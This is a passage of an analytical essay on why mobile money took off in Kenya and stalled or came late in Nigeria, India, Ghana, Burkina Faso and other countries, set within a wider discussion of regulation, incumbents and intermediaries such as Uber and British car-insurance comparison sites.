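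Regulators were often slower. Uber came to London in 2012, but according to the RSA's *Uber's free ride in London* (2016), the city's transport authority did not try to regulate it until 2015. Thelen, who compared Uber's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden, concluded that countries "have to act quickly or mobilise consumers to the cause". In a lecture reported in STIAS's *Regulating Uber* (2019), she explained that no politician wants to take away a popular service.

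Acting early may not be enough if voters can easily change their minds. In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) model a company that chooses its technology knowing that voters can regulate it afterwards. In another invented example, a new service causes each resident $3 a month worth of traffic and noise, which a rule would remove. Users will vote for the rule if the company has designed the service so that the rule adds $2 a month to their bills, but against it if the design makes the rule add $4. The second design may cost more to run, so the company needs high profit margins to afford it, as well as enough users to swing a vote.

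An early rule does not solve the problem in this model, because a simple majority can repeal it once people use the service. Gratton and Lee recommend rules that are harder to undo, such as those that only a large majority can change. The model's voters are unusually well informed and care about only one issue, so it is more useful for showing why a delay can matter than for estimating how much it matters.

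If the political explanation is right, an intermediary's market share should depend more on the law than on demand. A service that the authorities stop in its first months should stay small even where many people would benefit from it. One that has several years to grow should usually get new rules that accommodate it. Bans should be more likely where most users are visitors, where courts decide the matter, or where politicians feel sure of re-election. When a government lifts a ban, use should jump even if prices do not fall.

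### Where the two explanations agree and part

Both explanations start from incumbents that could lose customers, and can explain why a service people want doesn't reach them. In both, blocking also becomes harder as the intermediary gains users. The big insurer eventually loses customers whether or not it lists, and the council eventually loses more votes than it gains by blocking.

Some incumbents can block an intermediary by refusing to supply it, and others by putting pressure on politicians. Refusal works only when there are a few large suppliers, because a thousand small ones will not all stay away when each would gain by joining. Thousands of small taxi owners can still exert political pressure, provided they are organised. Bank-led rules for mobile money combine the two kinds of power, because a government that requires phone companies to work under a bank gives the banks a chance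 to refuse.

The behaviour of small suppliers is the best way to tell a refusal by large suppliers from a legal ban. When large insurers refuse to list, small ones can still sell through the site, so drivers find a short list of unfamiliar names. An enforced ban also keeps out the small insurers that would have joined, and persuading the large ones to list would achieve nothing until the government changed the law.

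## Mobile money: did the rules decide, or the lack of banks?

Kenya's central bank let a phone company start a payment service in 2007 and issued formal rules for such services only years later. Nigeria's central bank wrote its rules first, in 2009, and excluded phone companies. South Africa and India reserved the business largely for banks. Mobile money spread quickly in Kenya and barely at all in the other three countries, which suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. Access to banks may also have contributed, since South Africa and India had about twice as many bank branches per adult as Kenya in 2012, and people there may have had less use for the service.

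### How M-Pesa took off in Kenya

Suri and colleagues trace M-Pesa to a pilot that began in October 2005 with a grant from the British government's development department. The first customers were microfinance clients, poor people who took out small loans. After hearing from them, Safaricom made the product a way to send money to relatives and friends, and sold it with the slogan "send money home". According to PYMNTS's *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money*, M-Pesa attracted 7 million subscribers in just over two years, more than a third of Kenyans aged 15 or over.

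Many Kenyans had no convenient alternative to M-Pesa. In 2007 the average household lived 9.2 km from a bank branch, and 32% of households lived more than 10 km from one. The average distance to a cash agent was 4.9 km that year and had fallen to 1.9 km by 2011. In early 2008 M-Pesa had 3,000 cash agents, while Kenya's banks together had fewer than 1,000 branches.

M-Pesa's first users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans. This can fit the explanation that M-Pesa spread because people lacked good ways to send money, even though that explanation seems to imply that people with the worst alternatives would join first. A family that wants to move money needs a member who has some to send, and that was probably the one with a job in the city. That worker could use M-Pesa to send money to relatives who had not signed up, and so did not have to wait for them to join.

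Safaricom's size probably helped as well. Evans and Pirchio put its share of Kenyan mobile subscriptions at 68% in 2013. They also estimated how long mobile money took to take off in each country, meaning the time from the first launch until growth sharply accelerated. Set beside the largest phone company's market share, their estimates suggest that a dominant company speeds things up:

| Country | Largest phone company's share of subscriptions (mostly 2010–2013) | Months until mobile money took off |
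|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 68% | 11 |
| Zimbabwe | 63% | 2 |
| Rwanda | 50% | 29–35 |
| Uganda | 49% | 10 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 36% | 45 |
| Tanzania | 36% | 36–48 |

A dominant phone company was not enough for mobile money to succeed. The largest phone company had 71% of subscriptions in Mexico and 66% in Haiti, but mobile money had failed in both countries by 2015.

*Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* (Ezechukwu, 2021) describes how the Central Bank of Kenya decided to let M-Pesa start. Officials examined whether the service counted as banking, whether criminals could use it to launder money, and whether the system might break down. They concluded that it was not banking, partly because Safaricom kept customers' money in a trust account and could not lend or spend it. Limits on the size of transfers reduced the risk of money laundering, and a consultancy tested the technology at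 the central bank's request. Although no rules had been written for such a service, the central bank then sent Safaricom a "letter of no objection". New payment regulations followed in 2014. Kenya's banks opposed M-Pesa at first, through their trade association, but many later connected their systems to it.

### Nigeria, South Africa and India

In 2010, 46.3% of Nigerian adults lacked access to basic financial services, and the Central Bank of Nigeria hoped to reach them with mobile payments. Its rules let banks and other companies apply to run a service, but excluded phone companies. Officials argued that phone companies had no experience with financial regulation and could endanger the financial system. Phone companies could still carry other firms' payment messages, as long as they treated all of them equally.

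About 40 firms applied, and 18 received preliminary approval on condition that they built a system and ran a pilot within three months. Only two met the deadline. Safaricom, by contrast, had begun its pilot 17 months before launching M-Pesa. Ezechukwu reports that many of the licensed non-banks never opened because they could not afford a network of cash agents. The few that did open were probably too little known for people to trust them with money. In October 2013 Nigeria's 19 services had 430,000 active users, an average of about 23,000 each.

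*Innovations in emerging markets* (Pelletier, Khavul and Estrin, 2019) explains why phone companies were better placed than banks to build such a network. A bank earns much of its income by lending out deposits, while a phone company is used to charging for each small transaction. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a customer keeps $5 in an account and sends $20 a month. A bank that makes 10% a year on deposits earns 50 cents a year from the balance, while a 2% fee on the transfers brings in $4.80. A bank could charge that fee too, but it would first have to recruit shops to handle the cash. Phone companies already sold airtime through shops across the country. Nigeria's central bank therefore excluded the firms with the most suitable business and the widest network. In 2015 Nigeria had 3,567 cash agents, while Kenya, with a quarter of the population, had 65,569.

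South Africa's first mobile-money service opened in November 2004, more than two years before M-Pesa. Only banks could issue electronic money there, so a phone company such as Vodacom needed a bank to sponsor it. Vodacom offered M-Pesa on these terms and closed it in 2016. Another service, WIZZIT, offered people without bank accounts a full range of banking services. It had trouble with regulators, but Ezechukwu also cites a Harvard study suggesting that its founders had not looked closely at what people wanted to buy.

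The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, initially allowed only banks to offer mobile payments, and only to customers who already had an account or a bank card. The rule excluded people who had neither, and they had the most to gain. The bank's deputy governor defended the policy, arguing that lasting progress could come only through "mainstream financial institutions". Some phone companies got special permission to offer a more limited service.

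Evans and Pirchio's data show how the four countries compared:

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could phone companies run a service themselves? | yes | no | no | only with special permission |
| Income per head, 2013 | $1,316 | $3,082 | $6,621 | $1,509 |
| Bank branches per 100,000 adults, 2012 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Adults with an account at a formal financial institution, 2011 | 42.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 35.2% |
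| Active mobile-money accounts as a share of mobile subscriptions, 2013–14 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% (one provider) |

South Africa is weak evidence about the cause, because both its rules and its banks gave reason to expect failure. Nigeria is more informative. It had about as many bank branches per adult as Kenya, and a smaller share of its adults had accounts, so a lack of banks cannot explain why Kenyans took up mobile money and Nigerians did not. By 2011 M-Pesa may have led some Kenyans to open bank accounts, as Pelletier and colleagues report from earlier survey research, but that would not explain why Nigerians without accounts did not take up mobile money. The countries also differed in other ways, including income and the strength of their phone companies, so the comparison supports the explanation based on rules but does not prove it.

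### Evans and Pirchio's 22 countries

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Evans and Pirchio compared 22 developing countries where companies had launched mobile money in the previous decade. Thirteen were in Africa, six in Asia and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. They chose the countries after a first look at the evidence, to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded the work.

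Data were patchy, so the study classified each country using whatever figures were available on registered accounts, active accounts and the value of payments. Eight countries were fast successes, three were weak ones and eight were failures. It was too early to judge the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sri Lanka, and there was too little information on Paraguay.

| | Fast successes | Weak successes | Failures |
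|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Cash agents per 10,000 adults (median) | 27.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Income per head, 2013 (median) | $1,007 | $1,871 | $2,296 |

A country could count as a fast success before most adults used mobile money. Evans and Pirchio classify Bangladesh as a fast success, but registered accounts there equalled only 22.8% of the adult population in 2014, and active accounts were fewer.

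The figures for cash agents are limited evidence that a dense network brings success, because they cover only seven, two and six countries and the services were of different ages. Kenya's figure comes from M-Pesa's seventh year, and Mexico's from the first year of its service. About a year after M-Pesa's launch, Kenya had 2.7 cash agents per 10,000 adults, the same as the median for the failures. Shops also sign up as agents when they see customers coming, so a dense network is partly a result of success, as Evans and Pirchio acknowledge. Across nine countries, they found a correlation of 0.79 between the number of cash agents and the number of active users, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without Kenya, the correlation in their data falls to 0.40.

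They also concluded that mobile money takes off quickly or not at all. The fast successes took off in a median of 17 months, while services in countries where mobile money failed had been running for a median of 63. But Rwanda, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire each took more than two years, and some of the services counted as failures were still new. Mexico's were three years old when the study appeared, and Nigeria's had run for 47 months, only two months longer than Côte d'Ivoire's took to succeed.

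### Is heavy regulation usually fatal?

Evans and Pirchio's main finding is that heavy regulation is "usually fatal" to mobile money. By this they mean chiefly a requirement that banks take the lead, but also strict identity checks and limits on who can be a cash agent. They assessed how far each country's rules restricted phone companies, and their assessments give the following count:

| Restrictions on phone companies | Fast successes | Weak successes | Failures |
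|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Rwanda, Somaliland, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe | Philippines | Burkina Faso |
| Moderately heavy | Bangladesh | Ghana, Pakistan | Haiti, Madagascar |
| Heavy | none | none | India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |

Mobile money was a fast success in seven of the nine countries with light rules, a weak success in one and a failure in one. In the ten countries with heavier rules, it was a fast success in one, a weak success in two and a failure in seven. Ezechukwu writes that all eight failures had heavy rules, but Burkina Faso, one of the eight, had light rules.

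The count does not show how likely a country with light rules is to succeed, because Evans and Pirchio picked countries partly by their results. Suppose, with invented totals, that mobile money had taken off in 16 countries and failed in 80. If the rules were divided as they are in the sample, 14 of the 16 successes and 10 of the 80 failures would have light rules. Of the 24 countries with light rules, 14 would have succeeded, or 58%, compared with seven of eight in the sample, or 88%. Only 2 of the 72 countries with heavier rules would have succeeded, so the gap would remain large, but the sample exaggerates the chance of success under light rules.

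A more serious problem is that income predicts success almost as well as the rules do. All seven fast successes with an income figure had less than $1,400 a head in 2013, and five of the eight failures had more. Predicting success for every country below $1,400 would have been right for 12 of these 15 countries, though that line was chosen with hindsight. Predicting success wherever the rules were light would have been right for 13. The five countries with heavy rules also all had incomes above $1,500, so mobile money may have failed there because of the rules or because people had better ways to pay.

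Evans and Pirchio suggest that governments of countries with few banks may be readier to try light regulation because they have little to lose. In that case, the lack of banks would cause both the light rules and the demand for mobile money. Evans and Pirchio admit that they cannot separate the effects of light regulation from those of poor infrastructure, so they go too far when they conclude that governments must choose between light rules and a service that "sputters along".

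Dividing the countries by income as well as by rules gets a little further:

| Income per head, 2013 | Light rules | Heavier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,400 | 7 of 8 were fast successes | 1 of 4 was a fast success |
| Above $1,400 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

Somaliland, a self-governing territory without an official income figure, is in the lower-income group. Among the poor countries, mobile money succeeded much more often under light rules. If the rules made no difference and the eight successes fell randomly among those twelve countries, a split at least this favourable to light rules would occur one time in fifteen. This is suggestive evidence that rules mattered where need was great. The bottom row provides no similar evidence, because the Philippines was the only richer country with light rules, and its success was weak. We therefore cannot tell from this sample whether light rules would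 have made mobile money succeed in South Africa or Mexico.

Rating the restrictions required judgement. Uganda made phone companies work with a financial institution, and Madagascar made them partner exclusively with one bank. Evans and Pirchio called Uganda's restrictions minimal and Madagascar's moderately heavy. This may be fair, since a phone company with only one possible partner is in a weaker position, but Evans and Pirchio already knew that Uganda had succeeded and Madagascar had not. If Uganda had the same label as Madagascar, the first row of the table would read 6 of 7 against 2 of 5.

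The countries where mobile money succeeded all allowed phone companies to lead the service, or at least take a large part in it. Looser identity checks do not explain their success. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda required full registration of every customer, although a common identity document was usually enough. Mobile money failed in Haiti, Nigeria and South Africa, which allowed simpler checks for small accounts.

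### Countries that break the pattern

Bank-led rules did not stop mobile money from growing fast in Bangladesh. The main service, bKash, was affiliated with BRAC Bank and worked on the networks of the phone companies that had most of the country's subscribers. By 2014 Bangladesh had 50.8 cash agents per 10,000 adults, more than Kenya. Most customers, however, used the service like an old-fashioned money-transfer office. About 85% of transactions took place over the counter, meaning the customer handed over cash and did not need a registered account.

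Pakistan also required a bank to be in charge. Telenor, a phone company, worked around this by buying 51% of Tameer Bank, and the two ran Easypaisa through Telenor's shops. About 85% of Pakistan's transactions were over the counter as well, and Evans and Pirchio counted the country as a weak success. A bank-led rule therefore does less damage when a phone company can buy a bank, or when a bank is willing to build a network as large as a phone company's.

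Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso look like the best evidence against the rules as the explanation. They share a central bank, the Central Bank of West African States, and therefore had the same regulation on electronic money. Evans and Pirchio date the first service in both countries to December 2008. By 2013, registered accounts equalled 54.7% of the adult population in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.7% in Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso was also poorer, and only 13.4% of its adults had an account at a formal financial institution in 2011. Light rules and a lack of banks should both have favoured mobile money there, so its failure would count against both explanations.

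The evidence that Burkina Faso failed is weak, though. The 0.7% describes one small independent service, Inovapay, two years after it started. Côte d'Ivoire took nearly four years to take off, so it might also have looked like a failure after two years. The phone company Airtel entered Burkina Faso in July 2012, and Evans and Pirchio found no figures for its service. They took this as a bad sign because companies like to publish good news, but missing figures are poor evidence of failure. The comparison may only show that the phone companies in Côte d'Ivoire had started earlier.

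### Later studies across countries

Larger studies have tried to separate the causes by comparing many countries. In *Mobile phones for financial inclusion*, Lashitew, van Tulder and Liasse (2019) combined a case study of M-Pesa with regression, a method that estimates how adoption varies with one factor while holding others constant. In the case study, they stressed Safaricom's role as lead firm and the support of regulators who wanted more people to have financial services.

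Asongu, Biekpe and Cassimon (2020), in *On the diffusion of mobile phone innovations for financial inclusion*, obtained the data and reran the regressions. In the original regressions, which covered 102 countries, people were more likely to have mobile-money accounts in 2014 where the telecoms regulator was better. A typical difference in quality between countries (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.2 percentage points more adults holding accounts, when the average was 3.3%. But the quality index measures the regulator's openness, independence, resources and enforcement powers, not whether phone companies could issue mobile money, so it cannot test Evans and Pirchio's finding. The index also had no clear link with the share of adults who sent or received money by phone in 2011.

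The effect of lacking banks is just as hard to isolate. Asongu and colleagues objected that the original regressions included closely correlated factors, which makes the separate estimates unreliable, so they left some of these out of each new version. In one version, a country where 10 percentage points more adults had bank accounts had about 0.65 points fewer adults sending money by phone, as the explanation from need predicts. However, that version leaves out income, which has a correlation of 0.83 with bank accounts in their data. In the original regressions, the link with bank accounts disappeared when income was also included. The quality of the telecoms regulator had a clear link with mobile-money accounts in only one of the four new versions.

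In the original regressions, the share of adults with mobile-money accounts was about 9 percentage points higher in African countries than the other factors would predict. Evans and Pirchio suggest one possible reason: companies copied methods that had worked in Kenya. Several phone companies, including Airtel and MTN, ran services in more than one of the successful African countries. If companies did copy these methods, part of the apparent effect of light rules or few banks may come from being near Kenya and sharing its phone companies.

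Pelletier and colleagues followed 259 providers in 90 countries from 2000 to 2015 to see which foreign banks and phone companies launched a mobile money service after entering a country. Launches were more common where the law gave lenders and borrowers weaker protection, perhaps because weak law leaves more people without good financial services. Each extra point on a 12-point index of legal rights was associated with 21% lower odds of a launch. The analysis also included an indicator of whether the rules allowed phone companies to compete, but it recorded only the rules in place in December 2014. Kenya's formal rules came years after M-Pesa had succeeded, so with an indicator like this, rules that resulted from success can look like its cause.

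Launches are also a poor measure of success. Mobile money had succeeded in Kenya with seven services but failed in Nigeria with 19 and India with 15, the two highest numbers in Evans and Pirchio's sample.

### What would separate the rules from the banks

Banks can influence the rules, so the two may not be separate causes. In a brief for the LSE's business blog, Pelletier and colleagues suggest that whether a regulator later lets phone companies in may depend on how strong the banks' lobby is. A country with large, well-connected banks would then be more likely to have both restrictive rules and customers with less need for mobile money. Comparing countries at a single date cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the banks, however many countries are compared.

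A better study would record the rules as they stood before the first launch, since governments often rewrite them afterwards. The people assessing the rules should not know how mobile money fared in each country. The study should include every country with a service, not a selection of successes and failures.

Comparing countries that share the same rules could show how much need matters by itself. The West African countries that share a central bank differ in income and in how many of their people have bank accounts. If need decides, mobile money should spread furthest where the fewest people have accounts, once services have had equal time to grow. The same comparison is possible within a country, between districts near a bank branch and those far from one. It would have to allow for where phone companies recruited cash agents, because they probably started where they expected customers.

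The most direct test is a country that changes its rules while its banks stay much the same. If the rules had been holding mobile money back, use should rise soon after phone companies are allowed to enter, even where there are plenty of banks. If people had little need for the service, the phone companies that enter should find few customers.

Sri Lanka's first mobile money services, from 2007, were centred on banks and did not take off. In 2011 the central bank opened the business to other companies, and Dialog, the largest phone company, launched a service in June 2012. Dialog registered a million users in its first year, of whom about 200,000 were active. Active users were only 1% of the population, but that was about four times the share that Nigeria's 19 services had reached by October 2013. Sri Lanka also had 11.4 cash agents per 10,000 adults after one year, compared with 2.7 in Kenya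 at the same stage. The service gained these users even though 68.5% of Sri Lankan adults had an account at a formal financial institution in 2011, the highest share in Evans and Pirchio's sample. A single company's first year is thin evidence, but it suggests that the old rules had kept out a service that some people wanted. With so few active users, it is unclear how many did.

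## What became of the countries where mobile money first failed

In 2015 Evans and Pirchio concluded that explosive growth in mobile money "occurs quickly or not at all". If they were right, the eight countries they classed as failures should still have few users, and the three weak successes should have gained little. In 2024 the World Bank surveyed all of these countries except Haiti.

| Country | Verdict in 2015 | Adults who use mobile money, 2024 | Adults with mobile money but no bank account, 2024 | Adults who made or received any digital payment, 2024 | What happened |
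|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | weak | 78.3% | 42.5% | 80.4% | late success |
| Burkina Faso | failed | 44.2% | 30.9% | 48.4% | late success, short of a majority |
| Nigeria | failed | 32.8% | 3.6% | 54.5% | partial late success, through new firms |
| Philippines | weak | 28.8% | 16.7% | 40.3% | still weak |
| India | failed | 23.1% | 0.3% | 48.5% | a substitute succeeded |
| Indonesia | failed | 22.0% | 3.9% | 42.7% | still weak |
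| Madagascar | failed | 19.4% | 15.0% | 21.7% | still weak |
| Pakistan | weak | 18.4% | 9.0% | 24.6% | still weak |
| Mexico | failed | 10.4% | 0.6% | 41.4% | lasting failure |
| South Africa | failed | – | – | 67% | a substitute succeeded |
| Haiti | failed | – | – | – | not surveyed |

The fourth column is the share of adults with any account minus the share with one at a bank or similar institution. Digital payments include card payments, bank transfers, and wages or benefits paid into an account. South Africa's 67% comes from *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the same survey. The table has no mobile-money figure for South Africa. The survey typically interviewed about 1,000 people per country, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so Madagascar and Pakistan are roughly level.

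Ghana is the clearest exception to the 2015 rule. FXC Intelligence, a payments research firm, puts it among the five countries with the highest mobile-money ownership, with Kenya, Zambia, Uganda and Senegal. Ghana has also overtaken most of the countries that Evans and Pirchio classed as fast successes. According to Klapper and colleagues, the share of adults with an account of any kind, which is the upper limit on mobile-money use, was 73% in Uganda, 60% in Tanzania, 58% in Côte d'Ivoire, 50% in Zimbabwe and 43% in Bangladesh. Burkina Faso, a supposed failure, is now also ahead of Bangladesh.

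### Ghana: new rules, but growth began before them

Ghana's first service opened in June 2009, under rules that required a bank to hold every customer's account. The rules also banned exclusive partnerships, so that many banks could work with many phone companies. The ban was meant to encourage competition, but it probably discouraged investment, because a bank that paid to recruit cash agents and customers for a phone company's service would have had to share the resulting income with rival banks that had paid nothing.

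In July 2015 the Bank of Ghana, the central bank, replaced these rules. A phone company could now set up a subsidiary with its own licence to issue electronic money. Customers' money still had to be held in banks, and customers were to receive most of the interest on it. In 2018 Ghana linked the phone companies' services, so a customer of one could send money to a customer of another.

In earlier rounds of the World Bank's survey, the share of adults in Ghana using mobile money rose from 13% in 2014 to 39% in 2017 and 60% in 2021. This appears to separate the effect of rules from that of banks, because Ghana changed its rules while its banks stayed much the same.

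The Bank of Ghana counted about 1.0 million active mobile money accounts at the end of 2013, 2.5 million a year later, 4.9 million at the end of 2015 and 8.3 million at the end of 2016. Active accounts grew 2.5-fold in 2014, the year before the new rules, and more slowly in each of the next two years. The phone companies may have invested early because they expected the change. Or MTN, the largest of them, may already have recruited enough cash agents and customers for its service to grow by itself, in which case the new rules removed an obstacle to growth that had already started.

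Ghana also shows how hard it is to dislodge a service once most people use it. In May 2022 the government put a 1.5% tax on electronic transfers, which it cut to 1% the following January and abolished in 2025. The tax was unpopular, but mobile-money use rose by about 18 percentage points between the 2021 and 2024 surveys.

Ghanaians clearly need the service. More than four in ten adults there have mobile money but no bank account, the highest share of any country in the table.

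### Burkina Faso: the same rules with a different company

Evans and Pirchio judged Burkina Faso by Inovapay, a small service, and had no figures for Airtel, a phone company with 37% of the country's subscriptions. Airtel's service, run with Ecobank, was the first in the country backed by a large phone company, so mobile money had been seriously tried there for less than three years when the study appeared.

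In the World Bank's survey, mobile-money use in Burkina Faso rose from 3% of adults in 2014 to 33% in 2017. The regional central bank rewrote its electronic-money rules in May 2015, but the old rules had already let companies other than banks apply for a licence, so the change is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

Orange, the French phone group, bought Airtel's Burkina Faso business in 2016. It already ran the leading service in Côte d'Ivoire, with 66% of that country's mobile-money market in Evans and Pirchio's data, and it knew how to recruit and supply cash agents. Côte d'Ivoire also mattered because more than a million Burkinabè live there, and many send money home. From 2014 they could send it by phone from MTN's service there to Airtel's in Burkina Faso. Growth then seems to have paused, since only 36.1% of adults had an account of any kind in 2021, but the share rose to 51.4% by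 2024. Wave, a newer company that charges a flat 1% for transfers, had entered the market by then and may have contributed.

Burkina Faso can also be compared with countries that have the same central bank, and therefore the same rules. If a lack of banks were enough to create demand, Niger should have the most users of the three countries below.

| Country, 2024 | Adults with an account at a bank or similar institution | Adults who use mobile money | Adults who own a mobile phone |
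|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 12.7% | 5.7% | 53.7% |
| Mali | 18.4% | 48.4% | 84.2% |
| Burkina Faso | 20.5% | 44.2% | 87.8% |

Niger has the fewest people with bank accounts and by far the fewest mobile-money users, partly because almost half of its adults have no phone. But even among phone owners, at most about one in nine uses the service, compared with about half in Burkina Faso. Neither the rules nor the lack of banks can explain that gap. Income may explain some of it, and so may differences in how much the phone companies invested, which the survey does not measure.

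### Nigeria: new firms and a shortage of cash

Nigeria kept phone companies out of mobile money until 2018, when the central bank created a limited payment service bank licence that their subsidiaries could hold. The two largest, MTN and Airtel, received final approval only in 2022. By then two other companies had begun to win the market.

OPay, founded by the browser company Opera, opened in Nigeria in 2018. PalmPay followed in 2019, with backing from Transsion, a Chinese phone maker that installed the app on handsets it sold in Africa. Neither was a bank or a mobile operator, and both operated under a kind of mobile-money licence that the central bank had offered since its original rules and that had produced little by 2013. Paga, which had 56% of the market in 2013 in Evans and Pirchio's data, did not lead the later growth.

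OPay and PalmPay had far more money than the earlier firms. OPay raised $400 million from investors in 2021 alone, and both companies spent heavily on free transfers and cashback. From 2018 they could also draw on a national drive, supported by the central bank and commercial banks, to recruit 500,000 cash agents. Nigeria had roughly 34,000 agents in 2013, by Evans and Pirchio's figures.

OPay's remaining advantage was its connection to the banks. Nigeria had introduced a system for instant transfers between banks in 2011, and licensed payment firms could join it. OPay's first customer could therefore exchange money with tens of millions of people who had bank accounts, so the company did not have to build a critical mass of users from nothing.

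In October 2022 the central bank announced that it would replace the three largest banknotes, and gave people until early February 2023 to hand in the old ones. It did not print enough new notes, and cash ran short. Currency in circulation fell from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to about 1 trillion in February. Many banks' apps failed under the load, while transfers through OPay and PalmPay usually went through, and shopkeepers began to ask for payment through those two services. In March the Supreme Court ordered that the old notes stay valid until the end of the year, and cash gradually returned.

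The critical-mass explanation predicts that a temporary push can have lasting effects, and Nigeria is a fair test of this. By the 2024 survey, held in October and November, about twenty months after the worst of the shortage, the share of adults using mobile money had more than tripled since 2021. The share making digital payments to shops had risen from 9.1% to 28.4%. But two surveys three years apart cannot separate the effect of the shortage from that of the companies' spending. Mobile money was also growing elsewhere. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports from the same survey that the share of adults with mobile money in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 27% to 40% over those years.

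Nigeria's late success did little for the people the central bank had hoped to reach in 2009. Only 3.6% of adults had mobile money and no bank account, and about nine in ten mobile-money users also had a bank account. Some users may have described an OPay account to the interviewer as a bank account, so the true overlap could be smaller. Even so, OPay and PalmPay seem to have succeeded mainly by offering bank customers a payment app that worked. They also pay interest on balances, and the share of adults who saved through an account rose from 17.9% to 43.4%. Akintaro (2025), in the Nairametrics news article *World Bank*, links the growth in such saving across developing countries, including Nigeria, to mobile money.

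### India: phone payments without mobile money

India also allowed phone companies into banking, with a different result. In August 2015 its central bank gave 11 applicants, including Airtel and Vodafone, preliminary approval to run "payments banks", which could take small deposits but not lend. Phone companies still did not attract large numbers of customers, and Vodafone closed M-Pesa in India in 2019.

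By then Indians had an alternative, the Unified Payments Interface, or UPI. The National Payments Corporation of India, a company that the banks own jointly, launched it in 2016. UPI moves money directly from one bank account to another within seconds. A customer links a bank account to an app, then pays by scanning a shop's code or typing a short address. The customer can use one company's app with an account at any participating bank, and can pay someone who uses a different app and bank.

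India's earlier rules had put each bank's customers on a separate small network and kept out firms that were good at building apps. Under UPI, banks still hold all the money, but other companies can compete for customers. PhonePe, owned by Walmart, and Google Pay handled more than 80% of UPI payments in 2024.

Two government policies helped. A campaign that began in 2014 opened hundreds of millions of basic bank accounts, and the share of adults with an account rose from 35.2% in 2011 to 89.0% in 2024. Since 2020 the government has barred banks from charging shops for UPI payments, and it has paid the banks a subsidy in return. The government also withdrew most banknotes in late 2016, soon after UPI launched.

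UPI carried about 172 billion payments in 2024, or 160 for every Indian aged 15 or over. But only 48.5% of adults made or received any digital payment that year, including those who only received a benefit into an account, so a minority must each make a very large number of payments. One limit is that most UPI apps need a smartphone, which 42% of Indian adults owned, whereas M-Pesa worked from the start on the cheapest handsets. In Kenya, 89% of adults made or received a digital payment in 2024, although only 60% used the internet.

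UPI has not quite taken over by the majority test, even though it has made phone payment routine for hundreds of millions of people. South Africa's substitute for mobile money was more conventional bank accounts. In 2024, 81% of adults there had an account, mostly with banks that had been strong before mobile money arrived.

### Where nothing much took off

Mobile-money use in the Philippines, Indonesia, Madagascar and Pakistan has grown since 2015 but remains below 30%. The Philippines had light rules from the beginning, so its low use is evidence that light regulation alone does not lead to wide adoption. In Madagascar, fewer than half of adults own a phone. If all its mobile-money users do, about 42% of phone owners use the service, not far behind Burkina Faso. Pakistan's low use is partly due to low use among women, only 30.1% of whom own a phone and 11.9% of whom have an account of any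 kind.

Mexico is the clearest failure. Only 10.4% of adults use mobile money, and no substitute has filled the gap. In 2024, 41.4% of adults made or received a digital payment, compared with 43.9% in 2021, a difference within the margin of error. Just over half of Mexicans have bank accounts, which may be enough to weaken demand for mobile money without making cash unnecessary.

### Does "quickly or not at all" survive?

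The 2015 verdicts were better forecasts than Ghana's success suggests. Mobile money still reached less than half of adults in 2024 in eight of the nine countries with figures for that year where it had been judged weak or failed. But the rule does not always hold. Ghana's service was about five years old when its growth accelerated, and it was run by the same company that had started in 2009.

The evidence suggests that companies that stall seldom recover, with MTN in Ghana the exception. But another service can still succeed in the same country when a stronger company arrives or the terms of entry change. OPay and PalmPay succeeded where Paga and 18 other services had not, Airtel and Orange where Inovapay had not, and UPI where M-Pesa and its Indian rivals had not.

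Critical mass explains this pattern best, provided companies and governments can lower the threshold. OPay's investors paid for years of free transfers, and links to the banks let users of both OPay and UPI pay people who already had bank accounts. Need still helps explain which kind of service succeeds. Where few people had bank accounts, as in Ghana and Burkina Faso, Kenyan-style mobile money eventually succeeded. Where many people had accounts, the service that succeeded was a faster way to use the banks.

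Regulation mattered less than Evans and Pirchio supposed, though it still mattered. Nigeria's exclusion of phone companies probably delayed mobile money there by most of a decade, but other firms eventually built the service. India fits their account less well, because phone payments spread there even though banks stayed at the centre. Their 2015 sample could not have included a bank-led system that any app could join.

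## Car insurance: why comparison sites grew large in Britain and stayed small in the United States

No American government kept comparison sites out of car insurance, whereas governments in several of the mobile-money countries decided who could enter the market. Google opened a comparison site in the United States in 2015, and Admiral, the Welsh insurer that owned one of the biggest British sites, was already backing another. Neither came close to the position comparison sites hold in Britain.

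*Aggregation Metrics* (2016), an eight-country survey by the market research firm Finaccord, found that more than 40% of British people who switched car insurer or bought cover for the first time did so through a comparison site. In the United States and Canada the figure was below 5%.

### How a British site gets its quotes and its fee

When a driver finishes the form, the site sends the answers to the insurers and brokers on its panel. Each firm's software works out a price, and the site lists the prices. A driver who chooses one goes to the insurer's own website to pay, and the insurer deals with any claim.

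Compare the Market produced 42 million quotes in the year to June 2025, and about 10 million of them ended in a sale. Insurers paid it about £42 for each policy sold, or 11% of the premium, which works out at £10 per quote. They paid nothing for quotes that didn't lead to a sale, whereas an insurer that buys television advertisements pays for them even if nobody calls.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, found in its *Private motor insurance market investigation* (2014) that most of the insurers that advertised heavily paid less for a customer from a comparison site than for one from their own advertising.

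A site earns the same fee whether the driver buys a basic policy or adds extras such as breakdown cover, so it gains nothing by steering drivers to a more expensive policy. But insurers have a reason to strip features out of the basic policy and sell them separately, so that it appears higher in the list. Peter Duffy of MoneySuperMarket told the Financial Services Regulation Committee that critics exaggerate this. His site sells as many premium policies as basic ones, and twice as many of the standard ones in between. A survey that the CMA cites found that only 37% of people who bought car insurance through a site took the cheapest quote, though another 56% chose from the rest of the top five.

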